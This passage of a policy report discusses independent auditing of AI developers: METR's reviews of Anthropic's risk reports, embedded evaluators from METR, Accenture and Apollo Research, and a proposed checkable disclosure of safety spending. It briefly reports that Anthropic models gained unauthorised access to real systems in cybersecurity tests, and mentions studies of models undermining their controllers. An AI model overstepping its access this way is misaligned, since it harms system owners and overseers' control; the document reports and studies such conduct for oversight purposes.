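Three METR researchers then reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting, on whether its models might act against people's wishes when the stakes are high. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August report, and the researchers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or stop publication but did neither.

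Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A published safety share could similarly look better than it should if the company withheld the list of projects behind it.

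Anthropic gave METR far more access for its next review, sharing the private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted the company's main conclusion but found something important to question. The reviews covered different subjects, so they don't show how much difference the access made.

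Neither review measured the resources devoted to safety, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its compute. If a client similarly stopped a financial auditor from checking an important account, the auditor would have to report this as a limit on the audit and might refuse to give an opinion.

Even preparing for an outside review can improve a company's records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Dean and Larsen expect compute disclosures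 to have a similar effect, because a chief executive who has to sign a public figure will want to know it is right.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that it had opened its offices to six METR evaluators (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The company can't veto their reports, although it could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

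Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1bn in embedded evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) says that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but would prefer that a shared pool or governments fund it.

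Companies also pay their financial auditors, but in the United States, a listed company's auditor answers to a committee of independent directors, can't sell the company certain other services, and has to let a public regulator inspect its work. AI evaluators have no equivalent system.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, proposes that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It also calls for each company to use several evaluation organisations and give them the same access as senior staff doing comparable work. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only matters such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

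Accenture would struggle to meet the condition about other business, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. METR comes closer, since it takes no payment from Anthropic, but it still depends on developers for access. Developers can also turn evaluators away. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

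OpenAI has agreed to a trial with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company investigating whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. The team's access is limited to an agreed scope, but they can tell the public what the limits were.

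The trial does not cover how much OpenAI spends on safety. Safety spending is also outside the three areas where researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) want developers to begin: monitoring AI agents, restricting what those agents can do, and testing whether models are aligned. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. That schedule would also suit reporting on a safety share, since a quarter is long enough to reduce the effect of any single training run.

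Evaluators could check the resources developers devote to safety without inventing a new method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. A suitable claim would be "Safety research used at least 5% of our R&D compute last quarter" rather than "We take safety seriously."

### Cost, secrecy, security and false comfort

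Checking safety investment would cost the largest developers little relative to their spending. Suppose a full-time team of 40, costing $1m a year per person, checked one company. The $40m total would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly compute spending at its third-quarter rate. It would also be 2% to 4% of the company's estimated spending on safety research, so it should not come out of the safety budget. The company would also need to label its compute jobs properly, and researchers would have to spend time explaining them. A small developer might find this a burden, but could start with a staff count and a few agreed-upon procedures.

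Developers have a stronger case for keeping some details secret. A project list could show rivals which methods a company thinks are promising, and precise compute figures could reveal when it is training a new model. The main percentages would reveal much less. A company could also publish its figures a few months late, which would make them less useful to competitors but no harder to check.

The auditor would still see the secrets, as financial auditors already do. Developers that don't want to rely on confidentiality agreements might eventually use technical protections. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that copies data from a company's network and analyses it on computers with no outside connection, so inspectors could check what the chips were doing without taking the data away. The system is still a proposal and would add to the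 cost.

Companies have a security reason to limit who can see their logs, which might help a thief find their most valuable models. Each additional person with privileged access is also a possible target for spies. Embedding evaluators in the company is less risky than sending records to an outside office, because the evaluators can work on the company's machines under its security rules. An auditor checking a safety share needs job records and project files, but not the models themselves.

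The most serious of these problems is that readers may take an audited safety share as evidence that a company's AI is safe, when the auditor has confirmed only that the company used some chips for a stated purpose. The company could advertise the audit without mentioning its limits. It might also relabel other work as safety work to raise the audited figure. If the criteria were loose enough, the auditor would have to confirm that the relabeling complied with them.

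A clearly worded conclusion helps, but many people will see only the headline, so it would be safer to publish separate amounts for different kinds of work instead of a single official share. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be able to tell the public when they disagree with one another or with the company's staff, which would also make it harder to present an audit as a seal of approval. Readers can be falsely reassured without an audit too, since companies can already publish flattering figures that nobody has checked.

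### A minimum checkable report

A developer could publish a useful report without waiting for everyone to agree on what counts as safety. It would need:

- a full quarter as its period, with a new report every quarter
- total spending, total staff and total compute, including idle and rented chips
- separate amounts, not only percentages, for safety research, dual-purpose work, safeguard classifiers, and misuse and policy teams
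- the written rules for each category, with earlier quarters recalculated whenever a rule changes
- short descriptions of at least 30 projects that an outside checker has chosen at random, and the total compute of any projects kept secret
- an estimate of the error in each main figure
- the name of the executive who answers for the report
- a signed statement from the outside checker, covering what they examined, what the company withheld, who paid them and what they concluded
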